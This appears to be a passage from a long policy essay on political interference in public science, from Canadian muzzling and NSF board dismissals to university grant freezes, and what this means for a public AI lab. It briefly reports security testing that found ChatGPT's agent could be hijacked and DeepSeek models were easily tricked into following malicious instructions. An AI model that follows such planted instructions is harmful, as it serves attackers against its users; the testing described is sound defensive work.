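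The union had an interest in the survey's result, and three-quarters of those it invited didn't answer. The 90% figure comes from a question about speaking "freely and without constraints", so anyone who had to get approval first would say no, even if they always got it. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which interference had compromised health, safety or the environment, but many may have been thinking of the same few cases. The 37% is more informative because it concerns people's own experience. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had ever been stopped from answering questions, the 37% would still represent about 1,500 people, or a tenth of those invited. The restrictions lasted until Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the 2015 election and lifted them.

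### Dismissal and overruling

David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired the council that advised the British government on illegal drugs. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the government for tightening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. The Labour home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, saying that Nutt couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other members of the council resigned in protest, and the law didn't change.

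Johnson had a reasonable argument, since elected ministers decide which drugs to ban and a chairman who attacks their decisions makes that harder. But the council existed to assess how harmful drugs were, and Nutt had said in public roughly what the council had already told ministers. His successors could see that they might lose the job for doing the same.

Ricardo Galvão, who had less to do with policy, directed Brazil's space research institute, whose satellites detect forest clearing in the Amazon. In July 2019, after the institute reported a steep rise, the right-wing president, Jair Bolsonaro, called the figures lies and suggested that Galvão was working for a campaign group. Galvão defended the figures publicly and lost his job in early August. The institute kept publishing, and that November its more precise annual survey showed the most clearing in over a decade. Bolsonaro had removed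 the director but not changed the numbers, probably because they came from an established method whose results outsiders could compare with other satellite images. In 2023 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government put Galvão in charge of Brazil's main research funding council.

Ministers may also overrule scientists without replacing them. In December 2011 the US drug regulator was ready to let people of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, Obama's health secretary, ordered it not to, saying the manufacturer hadn't shown that the youngest girls could use the drug properly. The regulator's head, Margaret Hamburg, said publicly the same day that the evidence supported approval. A federal judge ruled in April 2013 that Sebelius had acted for political reasons, and the regulator approved the drug for all ages that June. Officials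 under Bush had delayed wider sales of an earlier version, so administrations of both parties interfered with much the same decision.

### The decisions nobody counts

These cases are all well known because something went wrong. Journalists, unions and historians record the grant a minister vetoed and the scientist a president dismissed, but nobody lists the findings that politicians disliked and left alone. We therefore can't tell from a long list of scandals how often governments steer science, because even a very low rate of interference would produce many cases if public research produces hundreds of thousands of findings a year.

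There is also a bias in the other direction, because successful steering may never become public. Birmingham's vetoes came to light only because of a Senate hearing. If Hansen had been less famous or less stubborn, NASA might have kept its press policy for years. It is also impossible to count the studies that gun researchers never proposed.

Repeated surveys are the best way around this, because they also reach scientists who have nothing to report. Eos' *The government sidelines science, but to what extent* describes how they can track changes within an agency and sometimes lead to reform. In 2013 the US Geological Survey improved its social media rules within hours of a critical assessment. Most of these surveys come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group whose *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) compares federal scientists' views under four administrations. Reports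 of political interference were widespread in 2018, under Trump. But the group says scientists at the drug regulator had also complained of it in 2012, under Obama, and opinions were still mixed under Biden.

In a 2018 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, 64% of respondents thought their agency followed its own rules on scientific integrity, but only 42% said they would report a breach and trusted that they would be treated fairly. An agency that relied on complaints would therefore miss many breaches.

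### Why a model would attract more steering

Politicians repeatedly interfered with public science when a finding embarrassed a policy, as with Soviet harvests and the Amazon, or offended their supporters, as with guns and contraception. Interfering took very little effort. They mostly ignored other research.

| Episode | What it took | How outsiders learned of it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
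| Soviet genetics | A Party decision, then mass dismissals | The Party announced it | 16 years |
| US gun research | A sentence in a law and a small budget cut | The law was public | About 23 years |
| Australian grants, 2017–18 | A minister's refusal | A Senate hearing | The projects lost those grants for good |
| NASA | Edits and spoken instructions | Hansen told the press | About 18 months |
| Canadian scientists | A media policy | News reports and a survey | 8 years |
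| David Nutt | A letter | Johnson announced it | He never returned |
| Ricardo Galvão | A dismissal | Galvão told the press | He never returned to the institute |
| Emergency contraception | An order to the regulator | Sebelius announced it | 18 months |

Of these cases, only the campaign against genetics required a dictatorship's powers. Public knowledge of the interference helped less than expected. The gun amendment was public from the start, but it lasted over 20 years because its opponents lacked the votes to restore the money. At NASA, exposure worked quickly because the agency's leaders hadn't publicly committed to the policy and could blame a few subordinates. The order on contraception was also public, but it could be challenged in court.

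Governments would be more tempted to interfere with a widely used AI model than with most research. Hansen's institute dealt with one sensitive subject, whereas a general-purpose model answers questions about climate, guns, drugs, contraception and the minister who funds it. Few people read climate papers, and NASA's press office could control what most of the public heard only by editing releases one at a time. A model answers its users directly, and a single edit to it can affect what all of them are told.

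This also makes the Australian figure of 1% less reassuring. Each veto there stopped one project without affecting the rest, but a minister who intervened in a public AI lab once in ten years could change what millions of people read every day.

Scientists whose work the government distorted could often publish the original elsewhere. Hansen could use journals and television, and Galvão's institute could point to its satellite data. Staff at a public lab might have no way to show users what the model would have output before the change, unless they leaked an older version or the lab had published that version's weights.

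A model with many users has some protection, because someone is likely to notice a crude change like the one on America.gov. An edit like Deutsch's to the Arctic release would be much harder to spot. If a model began adding "but this is not certain" to its answers about climate change, most users would probably take it for ordinary scientific caution.

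## Did the protections of American public science hold in 2025 and 2026?

Hansen and Galvão each faced pressure over one subject, and most of their agencies' work continued. From 2025, the Trump administration tried to redirect American research as a whole, which tested protections that Congress had debated for five years after the Second World War.

### The compromise of 1950

In July 1945 *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, proposed a permanent agency to fund basic research. Bush wanted part-time board members from outside government to control the agency and choose its director. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had a rival plan in which the president would appoint the director. Kilgore also wanted the agency to spread its money across the country and keep the resulting patents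 publicly owned.

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. The president would appoint 24 part-time members, who would elect a committee, which would appoint the director. President Harry Truman vetoed the bill. He objected to handing public money and national policy to people who were "essentially private citizens", and to putting two part-time boards between the president and the director.

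In May 1950, Truman signed a compromise bill that created the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president appoints its director and the 24 other members of the National Science Board, which sets policy and approves major spending. Members serve six-year terms, a third of which end every two years. A president can therefore fill eight seats every two years and should need two rounds to appoint a majority. But this delays a president only if members serve out their terms, and the 1950 law did not limit the president's power to end a term early.

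### The dismissal of the board

On 24 April 2026 the Presidential Personnel Office emailed every member of the National Science Board to end their appointment "effective immediately", according to *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some accounts give the number of members dismissed as 24, which is the number of seats excluding the director's, but *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (AERA, 2026) puts the number serving at 22.

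The White House at first gave no reason for the firing. *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the White House cited *United States v. Arthrex* a week later. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges, whom the Senate doesn't confirm. The Senate used to confirm the science board's members, but Congress dropped that requirement in a law streamlining appointments. The White House argued that the board might therefore hold powers its members couldn't lawfully use.

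Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said the board already knew about the ruling and had been careful to present its positions as recommendations. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, saw "a puzzling disconnect" between the problem and the remedy, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). Powell's objection is hard to answer because, if the board's powers were unlawful, new members appointed the same way would have the same problem, and only Congress could fix it.

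Former members suspected other motives. Roger Beachy thought the White House wanted to make way for advisers chosen by its nominee for director, and Keivan Stassun thought it wanted to stop the board from lobbying Congress against budget cuts. Neither offered proof. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, defended the dismissals, saying that every president expects advisers to follow the government's priorities.

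The board had lost much of its influence before April. Its former chair, Victor McCrary, said the White House budget office had told NSF's leaders not to show the board their spending plans, although the board was legally required to approve the budget. Another member, Marvi Matos Rodriguez, agreed with scientists who complained that the board had been too quiet. "We should have been speaking up all along," she said in Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

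By 17 May the White House hadn't said when it would appoint replacements. NSF's *Board Members* web page has only the words "Pending new appointments". In November two Democratic senators were still asking how a new director would restore confidence in the agency.

NSF had no confirmed director either. Sethuraman Panchanathan, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, resigned in April 2025, about a year before his six-year term was due to end. In March 2026 Trump nominated Jim O'Neill, an investor and former health official, who would be the first director without a background in science or engineering. A Senate committee planned to vote on O'Neill on 18 November without a hearing, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* (2026). The vote had been called off by that morning. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy,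 was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", in the words of SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026).

The White House can still influence who leads NSF when a nominee is delayed. The acting director, Brian Stone, plans to leave at the end of 2026. According to Zhang (2026), in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*, a staff memo said that NSF's leaders would work "closely with the White House" to find another acting director if the Senate hadn't confirmed O'Neill by then.

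### The grants that agencies ended

By the time Trump dismissed the board, agencies had already ended thousands of grants. The best figures for medical research come from *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminations through government databases and reports from researchers. Between 28 February and 22 August 2025, Grant Witness listed 2,295 ended grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study covers the 2,291 with available award amounts. These grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which $2.45 billion was unspent.

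That unspent money equals about 5% of the $47 billion Congress gave the NIH for 2026. Harvard and the University of California held 1,122 of the grants, or 49%. The administration was also suspending funding to whole universities, so the total probably overstates how many grants officials ended because of their subject matter.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers. Women led 60% of the terminated projects run by assistant professors, for example. But they didn't compare the terminated grants with grants that continued, so the study can't show that officials were more likely to end a woman's grant than a man's.

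NSF's cuts came in bursts. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that NSF cancelled over 400 grants, worth about $328 million, in April 2025, days after staff from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) arrived at the agency. Many of the grants supported science education for minority students. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, also said the agency would stop supporting research intended to combat misinformation. A public AI lab that studied how its own model spread false claims would have been doing similar work.

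Later totals of ended and frozen grants differ. The California Tech reports that NSF has ended more than 1,700 grants, while *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board* (Harvey, 2026) counts over 1,500 that NSF froze or cancelled in 2025, worth more than $1 billion. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 ended or frozen grants across NIH and NSF, with about $3 billion unspent. But Oliveira and colleagues count another 1,534 frozen grants at the NIH, which would bring that agency alone to about the same total. Grant Witness's records change as agencies report late or restore money, and some counts include frozen grants while others don't.

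Some of the cuts look crude. An NIH grant to study how nerve cells regulate immune cells in the retina lost $490,000. Science News couldn't establish why, but noted that the grant described the cells as remarkably diverse, and the administration had flagged the word "diversity".

NSF accused none of these researchers of wrongdoing. It wrote in its letters that the grants "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. That phrase predated the cuts. In 2013, government-wide guidance let an agency end a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient broke the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) explains that revised guidance in 2020, under Trump, added changed priorities as a reason, and that guidance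 issued in 2024, under Joe Biden, kept it. NSF's standard conditions had included such a clause since at least November 2020. For years, under presidents of both parties, researchers had therefore been agreeing to terms that removed much of their security, with little reason to notice.

### What the courts restored

In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the NIH had ended hundreds of grants illegally, and the agency began to restore them. Two months later the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of Young's ruling that required payment. It held that researchers who want their grant money back should probably sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. A different majority of five left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the terminations.

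Other results depended on the court. Rita Lin, the judge who later ruled for Anthropic, ordered several agencies, including NSF, to restore grants to University of California researchers while their case continued. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit challenged more than $1 billion of NSF grant terminations, arguing that Congress had told the agency to widen participation in science. A judge let those cuts proceed, The Guardian (2025) reported.

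Even a court victory could protect only some grant recipients. In *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant* (2026), Elizabeth Ginexi, who worked at the NIH for 22 years, quotes an NIH notice under which a court order blocking a grant condition exempts only the recipients it covers. She points out that everyone else remains bound by the condition until they win their own case.

The universities' clearest victory was over overhead, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. In February 2025 the NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead. Universities sued at once, the courts struck the cap down, and in April 2026 the administration let the deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass. The universities had an unusually precise law on their side, a provision in Congress's annual spending laws since 2018 that barred the NIH from changing how it paid overhead. Congress had used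 the same kind of provision, the Dickey amendment, to discourage gun research.

### Political approval of new grants

On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an order on future grants, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It requires each agency to appoint senior political officials to review new funding announcements and awards. These officials must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendations. Awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" and may not support, among other things, racial preferences, illegal immigration or "anti-American values", a term the order doesn't define.

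Agencies used to mostly follow the scores that outside scientists gave to grant applications. Some NIH institutes set a cut-off called a payline, and an application that scored better than the payline had a strong chance of funding. The NIH abolished paylines in November 2025. Its institutes still receive the scores, but they now also consider the director's priorities, the geographic spread of funding and how much money the applicant already has. Some of these considerations are reasonable, but the change makes it much harder for a rejected applicant to tell whether politics played a part.

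Ginexi says staff have flagged phrases such as "social determinants of health" as too vague. She also counts 17 NIH funding announcements in 2026 by mid-March, compared with 756 in all of 2024, and blames the new approval requirement. A spokesman for the health department blamed delays in funding on the government shutdown of late 2025. The shutdown may explain part of the fall, but an order that forbids new announcements without an appointee's approval would also slow them.

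At a congressional hearing in 2026, George Whitesides, a Democrat, cited Grant Witness figures showing that NSF's awards had fallen by 55% in number and 30% in value since 2024. Democrats also displayed a leaked chart of NSF's procedures that showed coordination with DOGE and the White House happening "outside of workflow" (FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026)). When they asked Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, about the chart, he denied that the White House helps choose which proposals NSF funds. The chart doesn't show that anyone at the White House chose a grant, but it suggests that NSF's ordinary records might not reveal it if someone had.

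In May 2026 the budget office and 41 agencies proposed to turn much of the order into a binding regulation. Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval* (2026) reports that peer review "remains advisory" in the draft and that agencies could end grants at their own discretion. The budget office could later amend the rules for every agency at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that the main law cited for this lets the office direct the executive branch but doesn't expressly let it bind anyone outside government.

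By July the proposal had drawn almost half a million responses and opponents were threatening to sue, Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports. It was still only a proposal in early December, according to McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026). But the August order already applied, so the delay protected researchers less than it might seem.

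### The case for political control

The administration's supporters argue that research funding was political long before 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, published a list of more than 3,400 Biden-era NSF grants, worth over $2.05 billion, that he considered left-wing (NTD's *DOGE Says US National Science Foundation Canceling Over $325 Million*). Babin argues that peer review is biased because it relies on academics, who lean liberal. On this view, appointees who overrule reviewers are correcting that bias.

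They have a point about Biden. From 2023 the Energy Department's main science office required applicants to submit a plan for making their research more inclusive, and reviewers judged the plan along with the science. The party that had won the election was steering research, and most scientific societies didn't object.

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Nature that research spending should match "the priorities of everyday Americans". Truman made a similar argument when he vetoed Bush's bill. Voters can't remove a panel of professors as they can a president.

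The weakness in this argument is that voters also elect Congress. Congress had told NSF to widen participation in science, and the administration ended grants that did so. Congress also rejected the administration's proposal to cut NSF's budget by more than half. When officials cancel work that Congress asked for, they enforce one elected branch's wishes against another's, which is harder to defend as democratic control. The administration also stopped projects halfway through, whereas applicants knew in advance about Biden's requirement for inclusion plans. About half the money for the ended NIH grants had already been spent on work that many researchers could no longer finish.

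It also matters whether the administration would accept its own rule with its rivals in office. The requirement that grants advance "the President's policy priorities" would let a Democratic president defund the research on the harms of gender medicine that Trump's NIH favours, and Babin would probably call that capture.

### The AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute was the closest thing the United States had to a public AI lab, though it tested frontier models and didn't build them. The Commerce Department set it up under Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help develop methods. Congress hadn't established it by law, so it had no board, fixed terms or protected budget.

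In March 2025 Wired reported that the standards agency had sent consortium members a new research agreement. In the old version, the agency asked for help finding and fixing models that discriminated by race, sex, age or wealth. In the new one, it dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked for, and told members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from.

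Both versions told researchers which biases to look for, and reducing ideological bias is a defensible aim. But the change took only a redrafted agreement, with no vote, dismissal or public announcement. Outsiders learned of it because someone showed the agreement to a journalist. The next administration could reverse the change just as easily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The consortium got a new name in 2026.

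The technical work continued under the new name. In 2025 the centre's staff helped OpenAI find security flaws in ChatGPT's agent that could have let an attacker take control of it. That September they published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found that these models were far easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions, and that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often.

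Soviet physicists had a similar experience. The government kept the expertise it needed for security and changed the part of the work that dealt with values. The DeepSeek report shows that a public lab can measure a government's influence on a model, but in that case the government was a rival. Staff who ran the same test for the White House's favourite claims would be measuring the influence of people who could close their centre.

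### Which protections held

| Protection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms on the science board | Trump dismissed everyone in one day | Failed |
| Limits on ending a grant | A clause from 2020 let agencies cite new priorities | Failed |
| Peer review | Appointees may overrule it | Failed as a barrier, though reviewers still score applications |
| Senate approval of NSF's director | A Republican chairman's doubts stopped a vote | Slowed the change |
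| Public consultation on new rules | The regulation was still a draft after six months | Slowed the change |
| Courts, on ended grants | Some researchers got their money back | Slowed the change |
| Congress's control of the budget | NSF kept its funding but made far fewer awards | Held for the total, not for its use |
| The ban on changing NIH overhead | Courts enforced it | Held |

The protections that failed depended largely on restraint by presidents and agencies. Presidents had let board members finish their terms, and agencies had followed their reviewers' advice, but little in the law required them to. If board members could have been removed only for cause, Trump would have had to give a reason for firing them, although *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about such rules, makes it doubtful that this would have helped much.

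The overhead ban was less ambitious than the science board but worked better. It forbade one specific act, and the universities that stood to lose money could afford to sue the same week. Congress could write a similar ban for a public AI lab, such as one forbidding any official outside the lab to change its model's system prompt. The ban would still need someone outside the government with the right to sue, and a user who received a slanted answer would find it much harder to show harm than a university would.

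## Would a university lab be freer than a government lab?

President Trump can't dismiss a Harvard professor the way he could dismiss the whole National Science Board in a day. A university has its own governing board, income and lawyers, so an official who wants to change what its researchers do has to persuade or threaten someone there first. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by four leaders of Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argues that universities can also put openness first because they don't exist mainly to reward shareholders. But a university lab would still need money, chips and engineers, and in 2025 the US government put heavy pressure on universities through their grants.

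### What academic freedom covers

A university may dismiss a tenured professor only for serious reasons such as misconduct, or in a financial emergency, and usually only after a hearing. Other experts in the field judge the quality of research through peer review. Professors also decide what to publish and which journalists to talk to, whereas Hansen needed NASA's press office to approve an interview.

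A tenured professor who ran an AI lab could therefore refuse an official's request to slant a model and tell a newspaper about it without being fired. The head of a government lab might be fired for either.

However, tenure protects a professor's job but doesn't oblige anyone to renew the lab's grants, supply computing time or keep the rest of the staff. Most of the people building a model would be engineers, postdoctoral researchers and students, many of them on short contracts. Even among US faculty, 68% held posts outside the tenure system in autumn 2021, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

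In 2025, for example, the government froze grants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Daily Bruin's *One year after $584 million federal funding freeze, UCLA research still recovering* (2026) reports that junior researchers in Carrie Bearden's neurogenetics lab lost their salaries until the money came back. Bearden said many junior faculty had left UCLA because they doubted they could keep their research going, and that people were still leaving a year later.

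### Why universities leave scientists in control

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives an economic reason for academic freedom. In its theory, an idea must pass through several stages of research before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative that doesn't. Until scientists have studied the idea, nobody knows which approach they will prefer.

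A university promises to let scientists choose their own research. A company's owner can't credibly promise this, because the owner will gain from directing the scientists once they start work. Scientists dislike giving up control, so the company has to pay them more. Aghion and colleagues cite research on new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid substantially less.

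Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scientist could earn 3 elsewhere, has a 60% chance of preferring the practical approach, and would want an extra 10 to do work they like less. The university pays 3. The company pays 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, but it can always insist on the practical approach, which succeeds half the time.

| Expected gain after wages | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage, success worth 16 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 16 − 3 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 16 − 7 = 1 |
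| Late stage, success worth 100 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 3 = 27 | 0.5 × 100 − 7 = 43 |

The company does better once success is worth more than 20. Early research therefore belongs in universities, because at that stage hiring scientists cheaply matters more than keeping them focused, and late research belongs in companies. In a richer version of the theory, the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research, so it is worth keeping an idea in a university for longer.

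The theory depends on the university keeping its promise. Aghion and colleagues suspect that it can because its administrators don't share in profits and so have little reason to spend effort supervising scientists.

### One model and hundreds of staff

Training a frontier model looks much more like a late stage than an early one. It is expensive and close to commercial use, and it needs everyone to work on the same thing. The saving on wages also matters less. If a university paid 300 people $100,000 a year less than a company would, it would save $30 million a year, only 3% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. It might not be able to hire them at all. Stanford HAI cites reports that Meta offered top researchers pay packages of $100 million or more.

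Control is a bigger problem when it comes to the model's values. In the theory, scientists can each follow their own preferences, but 300 people can't each write their own specification for one model. A director has to choose one for everyone and decide which experiments get the chips. Academic freedom would then protect the director's choices and everyone else's right to criticise them in print. That right makes steering harder to hide, but it gives scientists much less control than professors have over their own research.

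Open projects have run into the same limit. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that release their models openly. Participation was usually selective and centralised in the early phases, and broadened only after release. By then a small group had already chosen the training text and the example answers. The main exception it describes is BLOOM, a model built by over 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on a supercomputer. BLOOM shows that a large group can build a model, but it doesn't show that every contributor controlled it.

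### How grants became leverage

In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, accusing it of tolerating antisemitism. Much of the money was for medical research, but the administration's demands included putting the department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies under an outside chair for at least five years. Columbia didn't sue. It appointed a senior official to review its Middle East programmes, and in July it settled for $221 million. *The Trump administration engaged in a ‘concerted campaign to purge’ left-wing views* (Thanawala, 2025) lists that sum alongside Brown University's $50 million. The government restored most of Columbia's grants. Columbia also accepted an independent monitor for three years, although the agreement bars the government from dictating whom the university hires or what its academics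 say.

In April 2025, the Trump administration sent Harvard demands about its governance and academic practices, including an outside audit of "viewpoint diversity" in every department, according to ACE (2026), an association of American universities and colleges. When Harvard rejected the demands, the administration froze more than $2.2 billion in funding, and the education secretary, Linda McMahon, later announced that Harvard would get no new grants, as States United recounts.

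That September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had illegally punished Harvard for its speech. She also found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). Her order covered nearly $2.7 billion. By the time the government appealed in December, Harvard had received most of what it was owed for work under those grants (Harvard Magazine, *Trump Administration Appeals Order Restoring $2.7 Billion in Funding to Harvard*).

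At the appeal hearing on 5 October 2026, the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that only the Court of Federal Claims could order the payments. The judges seemed sceptical. Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that the government had not investigated or made any findings. The civil rights law in question requires a hearing before any funding is cut, and limits the cut to the programme where the discrimination took place. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

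The Trump administration suspended $584 million in grants to UCLA on 31 July 2025, alleging antisemitism, illegal affirmative action and the inclusion of "men" in women's sports. It then asked for $1 billion in fines and $172 million for a claims fund, according to Insight Into Academia's *Court Order Blocking UCLA Settlement Stands After DOJ Withdrawal*. It also wanted UCLA to comply with its views on gender identity and to screen out foreign students likely to engage in "anti-American" disruption. Rita Lin, the judge in Anthropic's case, restored most of the grants within two months. In November she barred the government from fining the university over these claims or cutting its funding without notice and a hearing.

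The University of California was negotiating with the government and didn't sue, but unions and faculty groups did. The administration dropped its appeal in February 2026, as CUCFA, one of those groups, announced in *Trump admin drops appeal in AAUP et al. v. Trump*. Lin's order remains in force while the case continues in her court.

The administration fairly points out that universities agree to follow civil rights law when they take federal money. It also argues that a government may choose what to fund. But in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in a separate case about University of California grants that agencies had ended because of their topics, according to Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026). Neither point explains why a complaint about campus protests should stop brain research,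 which officials froze because the university would miss the money.

An AI lab at a university would have the same weakness. Suppose the lab gets $40 million a year in federal grants and the rest of the university gets $600 million. A government that disliked the lab's model could threaten all $640 million, whereas a separate lab with the same grant could lose only its own $40 million. The university lab's director might accept losing $40 million to keep the model honest, but the university's president would hear from biologists and engineers who stood to lose 15 times as much. In Aghion and colleagues' theory, administrators have no reason to supervise scientists, but this threat would give them a strong one.

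Staff might also censor themselves before anyone asked them to. Lin cited statements from University of California employees who had stopped teaching or researching subjects they feared were too "left" or "woke". People who write example answers for a model could easily do the same, and outsiders wouldn't know which answers they had avoided.

Universities still defended themselves better than a government department could have. Harvard could draw on an endowment of more than $50 billion while it waited for a ruling, and UCLA staff could sue even though their employer wouldn't. But Columbia's leaders decided that paying was safer, and most universities have less money than Columbia.

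Foreign governments can also put pressure on universities without giving them grants. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, cites press reports that Sheffield Hallam University in England halted a human rights project after pressure linked to the Chinese authorities. Varma also cites press reports that British universities' reliance on Chinese students' fees encourages academics to censor themselves.

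### The other paymaster

Many AI researchers at universities also depend on companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined the public records of 135 AI faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and could determine how 83 of them were funded. Of these, 48 (58%) had received grants, awards or scholarships from large technology companies. Among 33 who had worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to such companies, counting past jobs and internships.

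These figures come from four elite universities and are several years old. They show that researchers had a possible conflict of interest, but not that it affected their work. A later study, *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. It also found that industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributes nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 to companies.

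Varma argues that companies now control AI research "not through prohibition, but through design", because they offer money, careers and access to computers to researchers whose work suits them. This plausibly explains which subjects researchers choose, though Varma's essay doesn't measure the effect. It is less clear that a company could use the same power to change the values of a university's model. The company could withdraw free computing time, but the lab could turn to a competitor, though it would have to rewrite some of its software for different chips.

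A company's values can also get into a university's model without any pressure from the company. Post-training takes many example answers and ratings, and the cheapest source is often another model. For Tülu 3, the post-training recipe behind earlier versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the examples and judge which answers were better. Ai2 disclosed this, and OpenAI had no say in how Ai2 used the results. But training on them probably passed on some of OpenAI's choices about tone and caution.

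### Who decides how Apertus, OLMo and Marin behave

Apertus is the closest of the three to a public lab. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained it with the national supercomputing centre on a public machine. The Swiss government appoints the presidents of both institutes and the board that oversees them, and parliament approves their budget, but the constitution protects freedom of research. The researchers, who were not elected, decided how the model should treat disputed questions. They wrote a charter based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and gave the public some say by surveying residents about it. They had another AI model score possible answers against the charter.

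OLMo comes from Ai2, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. His fortune has paid for most of its work. In August 2025, NSF awarded a team led by Ai2 $75 million over five years to build open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million in support. Ai2's researchers choose the training text and example answers and publish both. They now depend partly on NSF, whose standard conditions let it end a grant when its priorities change, and partly on Nvidia, which sells the chips they need.

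Marin, led by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, runs largely on chips that Google lends to researchers. Linåker and colleagues describe it as an "open lab" that makes its whole process public from the first day. Anyone can propose an experiment on a public website and read the discussion about it. The core team still decides which proposals to accept and which get computing time. But a sponsor who wanted a change would have to convince people whose reasons are public.

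None of these projects is near the frontier. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each text fragment it learns from. The largest Apertus model of 2025 has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion fragments, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest OLMo and Marin models of that year used about a fifth as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, or roughly 80 times as much as Apertus. Companies have released far stronger models since.

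There seems to be no public record of a politician or sponsor demanding that any of these three models change its answers. This doesn't show that the labs are well protected. Few people consult these models, so it could easily be that hardly anyone has bothered to steer them.

But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't protect the study of nerve cells in the retina. The OLMo award also suited the government. NSF presented it as support for the White House's AI plan, in the same year that the agency stopped funding research to combat misinformation. We don't yet know what NSF would do if an OLMo model embarrassed the president.

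All three projects do have one protection that doesn't depend on how many users they have. They publish their models' weights, so a funder could stop the next version but couldn't withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

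## Do government funders distort findings less than companies do?

Columbia and Grok show that governments and owners both put pressure on the people they pay, but a collection of cases can't show which of them distorts findings more. A fair test would give the same study to two teams, one paid by a ministry and one by a company, and compare their reports, but nobody seems to have run one. Researchers have instead compared company-funded trials with others, asked scientists how their funders behaved, and compared news outlets with different owners. Their results give little reason to think that governments distort less than companies do, though governments mostly distort different things.

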